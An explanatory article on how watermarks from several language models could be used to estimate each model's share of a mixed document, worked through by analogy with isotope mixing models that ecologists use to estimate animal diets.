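# Dividing a Text Among AI Models: How Many Watermarks Are Needed to Measure Each Model's Share

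## What does it mean to divide a text among AI models?

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, and a text watermark is a statistical pattern that the model's operator works into the choice of those pieces. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who holds a secret number called the watermark key can test for it. Researchers developed watermarks mainly to tell machine-written documents from human ones, and most of their methods assume that a document came entirely from one or the other. But many documents have mixed sources, as when someone asks one model for an outline and another for a few paragraphs, writes some of the rest, and pastes everything together. Dividing such a text among its sources means estimating how much of it came from each.

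Suppose a briefing paper is 2,000 tokens long. A token is the unit in which a language model writes, either a word or part of one. One model wrote 800 of the tokens, a second wrote 500, a third wrote 300, and a person wrote the other 400. Each of the four is a source, and a source's share is the fraction of the tokens that came from it. The shares here are 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.20. They add up to one, so any three determine the fourth. The verifier, who tests the text for watermarks, has to work out the shares from the finished paper and perhaps some watermark keys.

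Models split text into tokens differently, so the same page can have a different length for each model. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, report a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens for GPT-2 and 32,000 for the LLaMA models. A verifier who wants the shares to add up has to use one way of counting throughout.

Ecologists do a similar calculation when they estimate an animal's diet from the isotopes in its tissue. Their mixing models use tracers, which are measurable quantities whose averages differ between the sources, and can separate at most one more source than there are independent tracers. Nobody seems to have applied this rule to text, so applying it here is an inference from published results in two separate fields.

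### Detecting, naming, locating, measuring

Most published work on watermarks concerns detection. Li and colleagues frame detection as a test between two hypotheses, that a person wrote the whole text or that a watermarked model did. A good test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it seldom reports a watermark in a text that has none. Such a test would probably report AI text in the briefing paper, but it wouldn't tell the verifier how much there was or how many models had produced it.

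Naming the model behind a text is a different task from dividing the text among models. To name the model, the verifier compares the text with several candidate models and picks the best match, which makes sense if one model produced everything. For the briefing paper, the verifier would probably pick the first model, which produced some of the paper but less than half.

To locate passages, the verifier has to find where each one begins and ends. A verifier that did this perfectly could work out each model's share by counting, but doing so is difficult. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who designed an early watermark while at OpenAI, thought it possible in principle for long texts in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022). Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, point to a general finding in statistics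 that one can sometimes establish that a set of observations contains signals even when no method could identify which observations they are. A verifier might therefore estimate that 40 percent of a paper came from one model without being able to identify any of the sentences it wrote.

Measuring a model's share of a text requires more detail than detecting whether the model wrote any of it, but less than locating the passages it wrote. The 2025 study treats measuring shares as a separate problem, for a text that mixes human writing with the output of one watermarked model. The briefing paper contains text from three models, so the number of watermarks starts to matter.

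### Who would want the shares

Some institutions limit, or might limit, the share of a text that AI can write. Li, Wen and colleagues imagine a limit of 10 percent for legal briefs and academic papers, and perhaps 50 percent for homework. A court or journal with such a rule would need an estimate of the AI share and some idea of its error. It would need a separate estimate for each model only if the rule treated models differently, or if someone disputed which company's product had contributed what. Researchers who assemble training data may also want to know which models wrote the unlabelled machine text that gets into their collections. Social media platforms would like to know which models write the comment spam they remove.

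Investigators of influence campaigns have the best-documented need to divide a text among models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT account that the company linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians. Those reports mentioned locally deployed models from other companies, such as DeepSeek and Qwen. In October 2025 the user also asked for help planning an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same operation, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The related posts that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models.

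OpenAI's evidence consists largely of what the user typed, and it indicates that several companies' models were used in one campaign, not in one document. But an investigator who collects a campaign's posts can treat them as one long text and ask what share of it each model wrote.

Other campaigns have mixed their sources too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank that operators promoted with posts from ChatGPT. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the think tank's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. Some of the site's text read like machine translation from a Slavic language. A Russian network known as CopyCop seems to have switched models. The Next Web (2024) reported that analysts at the security firm Recorded Future believed the network used OpenAI's technology, but Recorded Future (2025) later identified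 two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 as the likely source of its articles.

### How a key steers the choice of words

Two kinds of evidence, fingerprints and watermarks, might distinguish the models in such a mixture. A fingerprint is an unintended statistical pattern in a model's writing, such as the frequent "this isn't X, it's Y" that Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives as an example. Commercial detectors look for such patterns and need no key. A watermark is deliberate and enters the text as the model generates each token.

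The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In Anthropic's example, a sentence begins "The weather today was cold and". Both "overcast" and "grey" are likely to come next, "sugary" is very unlikely, and a random number determines which word is chosen.

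A watermark changes where that random number comes from. The software feeds the key and the last few tokens into a hash function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key but is always the same for the same input. The software uses this output to steer the draw. Later, the verifier runs the same function over the finished text, recovers the same numbers and checks whether the tokens line up with them. The verifier needs the text and the key, but not the prompt or the model's probabilities. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, calls working without the prompt and probabilities the main technical problem his scheme solved. When someone pastes a passage into another document, its first few tokens lose their match because the words now in front of them are not the ones the software hashed.

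The detector uses the key to compute a score for each token, which papers call a pivotal statistic, or pivot. Text is unmarked if it carries none of the watermarks tested for, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Its writer chose the words without knowing the key, so the words are unrelated to the hash output, and the scores follow a distribution that the verifier knows in advance, whatever the text is about. In their 2024 framework, Li and colleagues extend this argument to text written by another language model that lacks the key.

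In the briefing paper, passages from the second and third models therefore score the same as the person's under the first company's key. Each key distinguishes only its own model's text from everything else. Even that would fail if companies shared a watermark. According to Google's *SynthID* documentation, models that split text into the same tokens can use a common watermark, and its scores alone would not tell one such model from another.

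### Three schemes and their scores

In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed the method now known as the green list. Before each new token, the software hashes the previous one and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. In the strict version, the model may use only green tokens. This fails badly after a word like "Barack", because "Obama" will often be on the red list.

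The soft version therefore leaves every token available and adds a constant δ to the logit of each green one. A logit is the raw number that the software converts into a probability. Adding δ multiplies a green token's weight by e^δ relative to the red ones, or by about 7.4 when δ is 2. A green token will usually come up when many tokens are about equally likely, but a token that is far more likely than the rest will usually be chosen even if it is red.

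The score is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. In unmarked text it averages γ, so a stretch of T tokens should contain about γT green ones, and the detector measures the excess in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried this on passages of 200 tokens with γ at one half and δ at 2. Unmarked text should have about 100 green tokens; the watermarked passages averaged 159.5. With the threshold at z = 4, or about 128 green tokens, the test caught 98.4 percent of them at a theoretical false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000. Repetition can upset the sum, because the same pair of words gets the same score every time. A person who keeps mentioning Barack Obama could pile up green tokens by accident, and so the paper recommends counting each repeated phrase once.

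Unlike the green list, Aaronson's scheme does not alter the model's probabilities, at least as far as anyone without the key can tell. It is usually called Gumbel-max, after the mathematical trick behind it. Aaronson described the rule on the podcast AXRP (2023). For each candidate token, the hash function turns the key and the preceding tokens into a number r between 0 and 1. The software then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token.

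Suppose "overcast" has probability 0.6, "grey" 0.399 and "sugary" 0.001, and their r values are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.99. Raising each r to the power 1/p gives about 0.32 for "overcast", 0.41 for "grey" and 0.00004 for "sugary", so "grey" is chosen. "Sugary" had the highest r but the lowest result, because an unlikely token needs an r extremely close to 1 to be chosen. Over many different contexts, each token is chosen at the rate given by its probability.

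The detector scores each token in the text by its r. (Aaronson adds up log(1/(1 − r)) instead, which gives extra weight to values close to 1.) In unmarked text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages one half. In marked text it tends to be closer to 1, because a high r made the token more likely to be chosen. In the exact distribution given by Li and colleagues, the probability that a marked token's score is at most r is the sum of p·r^(1/p) over all the candidate tokens.

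Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Google applies to Gemini and Anthropic has adapted for Claude, achieves a similar result with a knockout tournament. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) hash the key with the last four tokens and use the result to give every token in the vocabulary a row of binary digits, one for each round. Their illustration has three rounds. The software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them at random. In each pair, the token with the higher first digit advances, and ties are broken at random. The four winners are paired and compared on their second digits, then the remaining two are compared on their third, and the final winner becomes the next token. The researchers generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need over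 a billion candidates, but they also give a way to compute the result using the whole vocabulary at once.

The score is the average of the token's digits over all the rounds. Unmarked text has equal numbers of zeros and ones, so it averages one half. Marked text has more ones, with most of the excess in the early rounds, because each round leaves less freedom in the model's choice for later rounds.

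### Why predictable tokens carry little signal

All three schemes work only where the model has more than one plausible next token. After "Isaac Newton's *Principia*" (an example adapted from Anthropic), the next token is almost certain to be "Mathematica". The model will produce it whatever the key is, and so would a person. The token is then unrelated to the hash output, so its score is distributed exactly as in unmarked text.

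The schemes' definitions determine how quickly the signal fades, and the averages below are calculated from those definitions rather than taken from published measurements. They assume a green list of half the vocabulary and a δ of 2, and for the tournament they cover only the first round.

| Average score | Green list | Gumbel-max | Tournament, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked text | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
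| Marked, one token at 99 percent and another at 1 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Marked, two equally likely tokens | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Marked, ten equally likely tokens | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The second row is the important one, because the scores hardly change even though a watermarked model is producing the text. Such tokens are common. Li and colleagues recorded nearly 5,000 next-token choices by ChatGPT-3.5-turbo, and in about 30 percent of them a single token had a probability above 99 percent. The columns are not a ranking, since a tournament has many rounds and some scores vary more around their averages than others.

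Aaronson proved how much extra text this requires under his scheme. The number of tokens that a detector needs grows with the inverse square of the average entropy, a measure of how evenly the model's probabilities spread over the possible next tokens. Halving the entropy therefore quadruples the amount of text needed. His prototype at OpenAI needed a few hundred tokens of ordinary prose, but a list of the first 200 prime numbers contains almost nothing to mark, even if the list is extended.

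Entropy depends on the task as well as the model. Factual answers and computer code tend to leave a model less choice than essays do, and when a model lightly proofreads a text, only its few corrections can carry the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues add that larger models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training on human feedback can narrow the choice further. The strength of a watermark, meaning how far scores under the right key differ on average from those of unmarked text, can therefore vary between two passages that the same model wrote under the same key. In the briefing paper, 300 tokens of free-flowing argument from the third model could add more to the total under that model's key than 800 tokens of code from the first model add to the total under the first model's key.

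## Why do mixing models need nearly as many tracers as sources?

An ecologist who studies a bear's diet from its tissue can measure only averages over its meals, with each food weighted by how much of it the bear absorbed. A verifier who averages watermark scores over a whole document is in a similar position.

The averages that ecologists use most are isotope ratios. Isotopes are atoms of the same element with different masses. The ratio of carbon-13 to the lighter carbon-12 differs slightly between foods, such as marine and land foods. Ecologists write the ratio as a deviation from a standard, in parts per thousand (‰), so a carbon value of −28‰ means that the sample's ratio is 2.8 percent below the standard's. They do the same with the ratio of nitrogen-15 to nitrogen-14, which tends to rise with each step up a food chain. Each ratio is a tracer, and a food's values on all the tracers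 make up its signature. In *Best practices for use of stable isotope mixing models in food-web studies*, Phillips, Inger and colleagues (2014) count Evelyn Haines's 1976 work among the earliest studies of this kind. Haines studied how much of the diet of fiddler crabs in a Georgia salt marsh came from marsh grass and how much came from other plants.

### The mixing equations

Suppose an animal eats three foods with these made-up signatures, carbon first and then nitrogen: A at (−28, 4), B at (−20, 6) and C at (−14, 12). Its tissue, after a correction for changes inside the body, measures (−22.8, 6.2). If a, b and c are the shares of the three foods, the tissue's value on each tracer is the average of the foods' values, weighted by the shares:

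−28a − 20b − 14c = −22.8

4a + 6b + 12c = 6.2

a + b + c = 1

The last equation holds because the three foods make up the whole diet. Replacing a with 1 − b − c turns the carbon equation into 8b + 14c = 5.2 and the nitrogen equation into 2b + 8c = 2.2. The nitrogen equation then gives b = 1.1 − 4c, and substituting this into the carbon equation gives c = 0.2. The diet was 50 percent A, 30 percent B and 20 percent C, and no other shares fit.

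Stock, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing mixing systems using a new generation of Bayesian tracer mixing models*, give the general form:

Yⱼ = Σₖ pₖ μⱼₖ

where Yⱼ is the value of tracer j in the mixture, μⱼₖ is the average value of that tracer in source k, and pₖ is the share of source k. Each tracer supplies one equation, and the rule that the shares add up to one supplies another. With n tracers there are therefore n + 1 equations, and linear equations cannot fix more unknowns than there are equations. Two tracers can separate three sources at most, and separating ten sources takes at least nine tracers.

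On a graph with carbon on one axis and nitrogen on the other, A, B and C are the corners of a triangle, and every possible mixture of them lies inside it or on its edge. Phillips and colleagues advise ecologists to draw this graph before they calculate anything. Tissue at (−27, 11), for example, is within the foods' range for each tracer separately but outside the triangle. The equations still give a solution for it, which is 200 percent A, −250 percent B and 150 percent C. An ecologist who gets such a result has probably missed a food, used the wrong correction or mistyped a number.

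### Why the count alone is not enough

If C is moved to (−12, 8), there are still three foods and two tracers, but B now lies exactly halfway between A and C. An animal that eats only B then has the same carbon and nitrogen values as one that eats equal amounts of A and C. The shares are not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited carbon and nitrogen data would not determine them uniquely.

The general condition for a unique answer is that no source's signature equals a weighted combination of the others' signatures, with weights that add up to one. If two different lists of shares give the same mixture, the differences between the lists add up to zero, and so do the signatures when each is multiplied by its source's difference. At least one source has a nonzero difference. Dividing by that difference and rearranging gives that source's signature as a weighted combination of the others,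 with weights that add up to one. So if no signature can be written in that way, only one list of shares fits the mixture.

Negative weights also count, so the condition is stricter than it may sound. If four foods lie at the corners of a square, none of them is a mixture of the other three, but equal parts of two opposite corners give the same point, the centre, as equal parts of the other two.

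### Adding a fourth food

Now C is back at (−14, 12), and there is a fourth food, D, at (−20.5, 7). D's signature is a quarter of A's plus half of B's plus a quarter of C's. An ecologist can therefore assign 20 percentage points of the diet to D, taking 5 from A, 10 from B and 5 from C, without changing the mixture's value for either tracer. The ecologist can keep shifting shares to D in these proportions until B's share reaches zero.

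| Share of D | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 20% | 45% | 20% | 15% |
| 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 35% | 0% | 5% |

All four diets give exactly (−22.8, 6.2), and so does every diet in between. D's share could be anything from 0 to 60 percent.

Measuring sulphur isotopes as a third tracer might show which diet is correct. Suppose the foods' sulphur values are 2 for A, 10 for B, 18 for C and 14 for D. The diets in the table then give tissue values of 7.6, 8.4, 9.2 and 10, so a measurement of 8.4 would establish that D's share was 20 percent. But if D's sulphur value were 10, which is again a quarter of A's plus half of B's plus a quarter of C's, every diet in the table would give 7.6. The ecologist would have the required three tracers for four foods but still could not tell the diets apart.

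Even with too few tracers, an ecologist can still identify every share for some extreme mixtures. For example, tissue at (−28, 4) can come only from a diet of pure A, because A is a corner of the triangle and adding any other food would move the average away from it.

### What ecologists do with too few tracers

Most animals eat more than three foods, and most studies measure only carbon and nitrogen. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distributes a program called IsoSource for such cases. According to EPA's *Stable Isotope Mixing Models for Estimating Source Proportions*, the program tries every combination of shares in small steps, such as 1 percent, and keeps those that predict the tissue's values within a tolerance, such as 0.1‰. It then reports the distribution of each source's remaining shares. IsoSource also accepts tracers other than isotopes, such as concentrations of trace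 chemicals, because the equations aren't specific to isotopes.

For four foods in steps of 1 percent, there are 176,851 combinations to try. In the example, the combinations that fit would lie close to the diets in the table, but the tolerance would widen the range. A diet of 30 percent A and 70 percent D gives (−22.75, 6.1), which is within 0.1‰ of the measured values, so the upper limit for D would rise from 60 percent to about 70.

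Other evidence can narrow the ranges again. EPA's *Post-processing IsoSource Results* describes how to extract only the solutions that also satisfy constraints from outside the isotope data. For instance, if the animal's droppings showed that B made up at least 10 percent of its diet, D could not exceed 40 percent in the exact solutions.

Ecologists can also merge sources, either before or after the calculation. Merging afterwards is safer because it only adds up the shares within each feasible solution, which requires no new assumptions. Phillips and colleagues give the example of people who lived on the California coast about 7,000 years ago. Seals and their relatives could have made up 4 to 48 percent of the diet, shellfish 0 to 36 percent and marine fish 0 to 68 percent. Those ranges are wide, but in every feasible solution the three together made up 70 to 84 percent. The ecologists could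 therefore conclude that these people ate mainly seafood, without knowing which kind.

Merging sources beforehand requires a single signature for the combined source. In the made-up example, B and D have similar signatures, which average to (−20.25, 6.5). With that average in place of B and D, the equations have a unique solution of 45 percent A, 40 percent B and D together, and 15 percent C. But using a simple average assumes that the animal ate B and D in equal amounts. Without that assumption, the table shows that the two together could make up anything from 30 to 60 percent. For this reason, *Combining sources in stable isotope mixing models* recommends merging beforehand only when the signatures do not differ significantly and the sources are related in some useful way.

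Ward, Semmens and colleagues (2011), in *A quantitative approach to combine sources in stable isotope mixing models*, choose the groups statistically instead. Their method can group very different foods if their combined contribution fits the animal's tissue. When they tried it on coastal mink in Alaska, the most probable arrangement kept all seven foods separate, but the next step towards grouping would have combined rodents, ducks and shrimp. They warn that the method will not fix a study in which the foods' isotope values are badly placed relative to one another.

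Since 2008, ecologists have increasingly used Bayesian mixing models, which give an answer for any number of sources. Such a model starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible diet before anyone looks at the tissue. It then raises the probability of diets that predict the tissue well and lowers that of the others to give the posterior. It can also allow for variation within each food and uncertainty in the corrections, which is hard to do in IsoSource.

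The default prior in MixSIAR, the software that Stock and colleagues introduce, treats all combinations of shares as equally likely. With four foods, it gives each one an average share of 25 percent and a 58 percent chance of being below that average, so it is not neutral about any single food's share. Users can supply their own prior instead. In an example from Stock and colleagues, the stomachs of ten rainbow trout contained 30 eggs, 8 fish and 25 invertebrates. Entering those counts directly would give the prior the weight of 63 observations and leave most other diets with very little probability. They suggest scaling the counts down to a total weight of three, one for each food, to match the total weight of the default prior.

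If we combined the default prior with perfectly accurate measurements of the four foods in the table, the posterior would be spread evenly over the feasible diets. D's share would average 30 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 58.5 percent. The measurements limit D's share to at most 60 percent, but the average of 30 comes from the prior, which makes every feasible diet equally likely and so puts the average in the middle of the range.

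### The dispute over averages

Fry (2013), in *Alternative approaches for solving underdetermined isotope mixing problems*, objected to such averages because they mix what the data support with what the analyst assumed. Fry proposed adding the minimum shares of all the sources and treating the total as the part of the solution that the data support. In the four-food example, the minimums are 35 percent for A, 5 percent for C and zero for B and D, so the total is 40 percent, whereas without D it would be 100 percent.

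Semmens, Ward and colleagues, who had developed several Bayesian models, replied in *Statistical basis and outputs of stable isotope mixing models* (2013) that Fry had misdescribed what IsoSource and the Bayesian programs produce. They said Fry's own method depended on a subjective reading of graphs, attached no probabilities to the shares, and was of little use for complicated cases such as populations divided into groups. They reanalysed Fry's example, which had four sources and two tracers, and argued that a properly interpreted posterior can show several peaks and how the shares vary together, as well as the uncertainty in each share.

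Fry held to the same position in *Minmax solutions for underdetermined isotope mixing problems* (2013), which argues that mixing-model programs "go a step too far" when they produce means and medians from too few tracers. The paper recommends treating all feasible solutions as equally likely and reporting only the minimum and maximum share for each source.

Semmens and colleagues are right that a full posterior contains more than a list of ranges. In the example, it would show that D can rise only if B falls by half as much, which can't be learned from the separate ranges of 0 to 60 percent for D and 0 to 30 percent for B. Treating all feasible solutions as equally likely is itself a prior, and it is the one that puts D's average at 30 percent. But reporting only the minimum and maximum doesn't require that assumption, and Fry's argument about the averages seems stronger. More measurements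 of carbon and nitrogen would never move D's average from where the prior put it, and a different prior would give a different average.

The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Phillips and colleagues, who include Semmens and Ward, describe a study of Brent geese in which the estimated shares of a green alga and eelgrass were strongly linked, so a high value for one meant a low value for the other. They write that no amount of extra data could have reduced this part of the uncertainty. The EPA likewise tells IsoSource users to report the whole distribution of solutions, not just the mean.

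The prior can largely determine the result even when there are enough tracers. *Resource polygon geometry predicts Bayesian stable isotope mixing model bias* (Brett, 2014) measured the area of the triangle that three foods form on the graph, in units of the variation within each food. If the triangle is equilateral and its area is below 3.4, the output mostly reflects the prior assumption that the animal eats everything equally. The triangle formed by A, B and C isn't equilateral, so this threshold is only a rough guide. Its area is 18 if values within each food have a standard deviation of 1‰ on both tracers, but only 2.9 if the standard deviation is 2.5‰. Brett estimated that the bias in 85 published triangles, all from studies with two tracers for three foods, averaged 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 28.

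Galloway, Brett and colleagues (2015), in *A Fatty Acid Based Bayesian Approach for Inferring Diet in Aquatic Consumers*, tested what more tracers could do. They simulated water fleas that had eaten 80 percent diatoms, a kind of alga, and 10 percent each of two other foods. With carbon and nitrogen isotopes, the Bayesian model put diatoms at 52 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 91. With a profile of 26 fatty acids it gave 82 percent, with an interval from 63 to 92. (The fatty acids provide 25 independent tracers at most if their proportions add up to one, because the last proportion follows from the others.)

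The comparison is imperfect because one of the two minor foods differed between the tests. But each test had only three foods, so two isotopes should have been enough, judging by number alone. They failed because the foods' isotope values overlapped. Carbon values within a food varied with a standard deviation of 2 to 3‰, while the foods' averages were only about 2 to 6‰ apart. The fatty acids probably did better because there were more of them and they differed more clearly between foods.

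### Unequal concentrations

Even with enough well-separated tracers, the equations give wrong answers if they don't describe how the mixture formed. As written above, they assume that a food supplying 20 percent of an animal's carbon also supplies 20 percent of its nitrogen. This is badly wrong for a food such as fat, which has plenty of carbon and hardly any nitrogen. Phillips and Koch (2002), in *Incorporating concentration dependence in stable isotope mixing models*, therefore weight each food's share by its concentration of the element. Their equation for each tracer can be rearranged as:

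Σₖ pₖ cⱼₖ (μⱼₖ − Yⱼ) = 0

where cⱼₖ is the concentration in source k of the element that tracer j measures. The shares still enter linearly, so n tracers can still separate n + 1 sources. The ecologist has to know the concentrations as well as the signatures.

Phillips and Koch tried this on captive mink fed a diet of half salmon, a quarter lean beef and a quarter beef fat by weight. From the isotopes in the animals' body fat, the ordinary equations gave 62 percent salmon, −21 percent lean beef and 58 percent beef fat. The weighted equations gave 49, 28 and 23 percent. Beef fat had supplied 30 percent of the carbon in the diet but only 4 percent of the nitrogen. Similarly, a passage of code can supply many of a document's tokens but little of its watermark signal. The weighted estimates may be so close to the true diet partly by luck, since Phillips and Koch took their carbon corrections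 for mink fat from research on humans.

Weighting by concentration can change estimates just as much for wild animals, though nobody knows their true diets. For black bears living apart from brown bears on Alaska's Kenai Peninsula, it cut the estimated share of salmon from 23 percent to 1 percent.

### Isotope ratios that shift in the body

The correction assumed in the first example is itself a large source of error. Animals digest and excrete light and heavy isotopes at different rates, so the isotope ratios in their tissue differ slightly from those in their food. Early studies put this shift at about 1‰ for carbon and 3‰ for nitrogen, but later ones found that it varies with the species, the tissue and the quality of the diet, among other things. Ecologists correct for the shift by either subtracting it from the tissue's values or adding it to the foods'.

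A small error in the shift can noticeably change the estimated shares. If an ecologist subtracts half a unit too little from the nitrogen value in the three-food example, the corrected value is 6.7 instead of 6.2. The equations then give 58 percent A, 11 percent B and 31 percent C, when the true shares are 50, 30 and 20. The result looks reasonable, and taking more tissue samples wouldn't correct it. In studies that trace an animal's food back to plants or algae, the ecologist has to apply the shift once for each step in the food chain, so the error builds up with each step.

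For some animals, particularly omnivores, the shift depends on the diet. The body may also send dietary protein mainly to muscle and dietary fat mainly to body fat, so that different tissues seem to reflect different diets. Phillips and colleagues know of no general formula for these effects. They suggest using a wider margin of uncertainty around the shift in a Bayesian model, which makes the answer less precise but better reflects what is known.

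### A source left out

These calculations assume that the ecologist has listed every source. Leaving out a food that made up 5 percent of the diet can change the estimate for another food by much more than 5 percentage points. Phillips and colleagues constructed an example in which the true diet was 40 percent A, 15 percent B, 40 percent C and 5 percent D. (These foods have different signatures from the earlier ones with the same letters.) Without D, the equations give 50 percent A, no B and 50 percent C, so the errors are +10, −15 and +10 points. If D had made up 25 percent of the diet, the errors would have been +50, −75 and +50 points.

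These figures follow from the uniqueness condition. When a source is left out, the solution replaces it with a combination of the remaining sources, which in this example is 2A − 3B + 2C. Each remaining source's error is its weight in that combination multiplied by D's share. The weights add up to one, so the errors always add up to the missing share, but individual weights can be large if the missing source lies far outside the others on the graph. Dropping a food because its signature is very unlike the animal's, as an ecologist may be tempted to do, may cause the largest errors.

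The graph won't necessarily reveal that a food is missing. Suppose the animal in the earlier four-food table ate 45 percent A, 20 percent B, 15 percent C and 20 percent D, but the ecologist doesn't know about D. Calculating the diet from carbon and nitrogen then gives 50 percent A, 30 percent B and 20 percent C, and the tissue lies inside the triangle formed by those three foods, just as it would if the animal had eaten nothing else.

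A spare tracer would help. Those shares predict a sulphur value of 7.6, but the tissue would measure 8.4, so the ecologist would know that something was wrong. The mismatch alone would not show whether a food was missing or a correction was faulty. If D's sulphur value happened to be 10, there would be no mismatch.

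## How many tracers do several watermarks provide?

If several models write with separate watermark keys, a verifier who holds the keys can score the whole document under each key and use each key's average score as a tracer. We assume for now that the verifier knows how strong each watermark is and that the document consists of unedited passages placed end to end.

Published work comes close to this calculation. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) estimate the share of a single watermarked model, and *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives bounds on such a share, even for passages chosen because the evidence there looked strong. In *Token-Level Attribution of Multi-Mode LLM Watermarks*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) allow several keys in one document, but they label each token with a key and do not estimate shares. The equations below are inferred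 by putting their description of the scores into the ecologists' mixing equations.

### One key for each model

Zhou and colleagues assume that at most one key influenced the choice of each token, so the token scores like unmarked text under all the others. (They leave out any position where the preceding few tokens have already occurred in the document.)

Let μ₀ be the average score of unmarked text and dⱼ the strength of model j's watermark. Three models and a pool of unmarked text then have these signatures:

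| Source | Average under A's key | Average under B's key | Average under C's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | μ₀ + d_A | μ₀ | μ₀ |
| Model B | μ₀ | μ₀ + d_B | μ₀ |
| Model C | μ₀ | μ₀ | μ₀ + d_C |
| Unmarked text | μ₀ | μ₀ | μ₀ |

Every source contributes μ₀ to the document's average under key j, and only model j contributes anything more. The mixing equation therefore reduces to:

Yⱼ = μ₀ + dⱼpⱼ

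where Yⱼ is the document's average under key j and pⱼ is model j's share. Subtracting μ₀ and dividing by dⱼ gives the share, and whatever the models leave over is unmarked text. So K keys separate K models and one pool of unmarked text, or K + 1 sources, which is the most that K tracers can separate.

The uniqueness condition also holds if every watermark has some strength. Model A is the only source whose average under A's key differs from μ₀, so no combination of the other signatures can equal A's. The same is true of B and C. Any combination of the three models whose weights add up to one differs from μ₀ under at least one key, so it can't match unmarked text either.

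### A 1,000-token example

Suppose that three models use green-list watermarks, that half of all tokens are green by chance, and that each model picks a green token 75 percent of the time under its own key. A document of 1,000 tokens should then contain about this many green ones:

| Source | Tokens | Green under A's key | Green under B's key | Green under C's key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 400 | 300 | 200 | 200 |
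| Model B | 300 | 150 | 225 | 150 |
| Model C | 100 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Unmarked | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 575 | 525 |

The verifier sees only the total green rates of 60, 57.5 and 52.5 percent, which exceed 50 percent by 10, 7.5 and 2.5 points. A document written entirely by one of the models would exceed 50 percent by 25 points under that model's key, so the shares are 10/25, 7.5/25 and 2.5/25, or 40, 30 and 10 percent. The remaining 20 percent is unmarked. In a real document, the counts would vary around these expected values, and the estimates would vary with them.

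Now suppose the verifier doesn't have C's key. The other two keys still give 40 percent for A and 30 percent for B, but C's tokens now count as unmarked, which raises the unmarked share to 30 percent. A missing key therefore leaves the other models' shares unchanged, whereas an ecologist who overlooks a food can get badly wrong shares for the others. A company could measure its own model's share of a document without knowing what else went into it. Because the unmarked share may include text from other models, it is only an upper limit on what people wrote.

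Since each equation contains only one model's share, the models don't need to use the same scheme. A could use a green list, B Gumbel-max and C a tournament, as long as the verifier uses the right baseline and strength for each. The verifier has to tokenize the text with each model's own tokenizer before scoring it, so the three shares would refer to slightly different token counts. Weighting each token's score by the token's length in characters would put the shares on a common scale.

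Labelling each token and counting the labels can give the wrong share. When Zhou and colleagues tested text from OPT-1.3B, a small open model, a single-key test with a false-positive rate of 5 percent detected only 42 percent of the marked tokens. If that model had written 400 of 1,000 tokens, the test would flag about 168 of them and 30 of the others, or 198 in total, for an estimated share of about 20 percent instead of 40. The verifier can correct this by treating the flag as another score, which averages 0.05 in unmarked text and 0.42 in marked text. Then (0.198 − 0.05)/(0.42 − 0.05) gives 0.40 again.

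Extra keys make labelling even harder. If the verifier assigns each token to the key with the highest score above the single-key threshold, the false-positive rate per token rises from 5 percent with one key to 9.8 percent with two and 80.6 percent with 32. Zhou and colleagues' method avoids this by setting a stricter threshold and considering neighbouring tokens, which usually come from the same source. Averaging doesn't require the verifier to choose a key for each token.

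The same equations apply when a single model is used in different roles. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a company could use one key when its model polishes a person's draft and another when it writes from scratch. The averages would then show how much of the document came from each kind of use.

### Unmarked sources and shared keys

Suppose the 200 unmarked tokens consist of 120 from a model without a watermark and 80 from a person. Both sources average 50 percent green under every key, so no number of keys can separate them. An ecologist who can't tell two foods apart can measure another isotope, but nobody can add a watermark to a text that already exists. Dividing the unmarked tokens between the model and the person requires other evidence, such as fingerprints.

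Two models that share a key cause a similar problem. If A and B had the same key and the same strength, the green rate under that key would be 67.5 percent. The verifier could conclude that A and B wrote a combined 70 percent of the document, but any split of that 70 percent between them would fit the green rate equally well.

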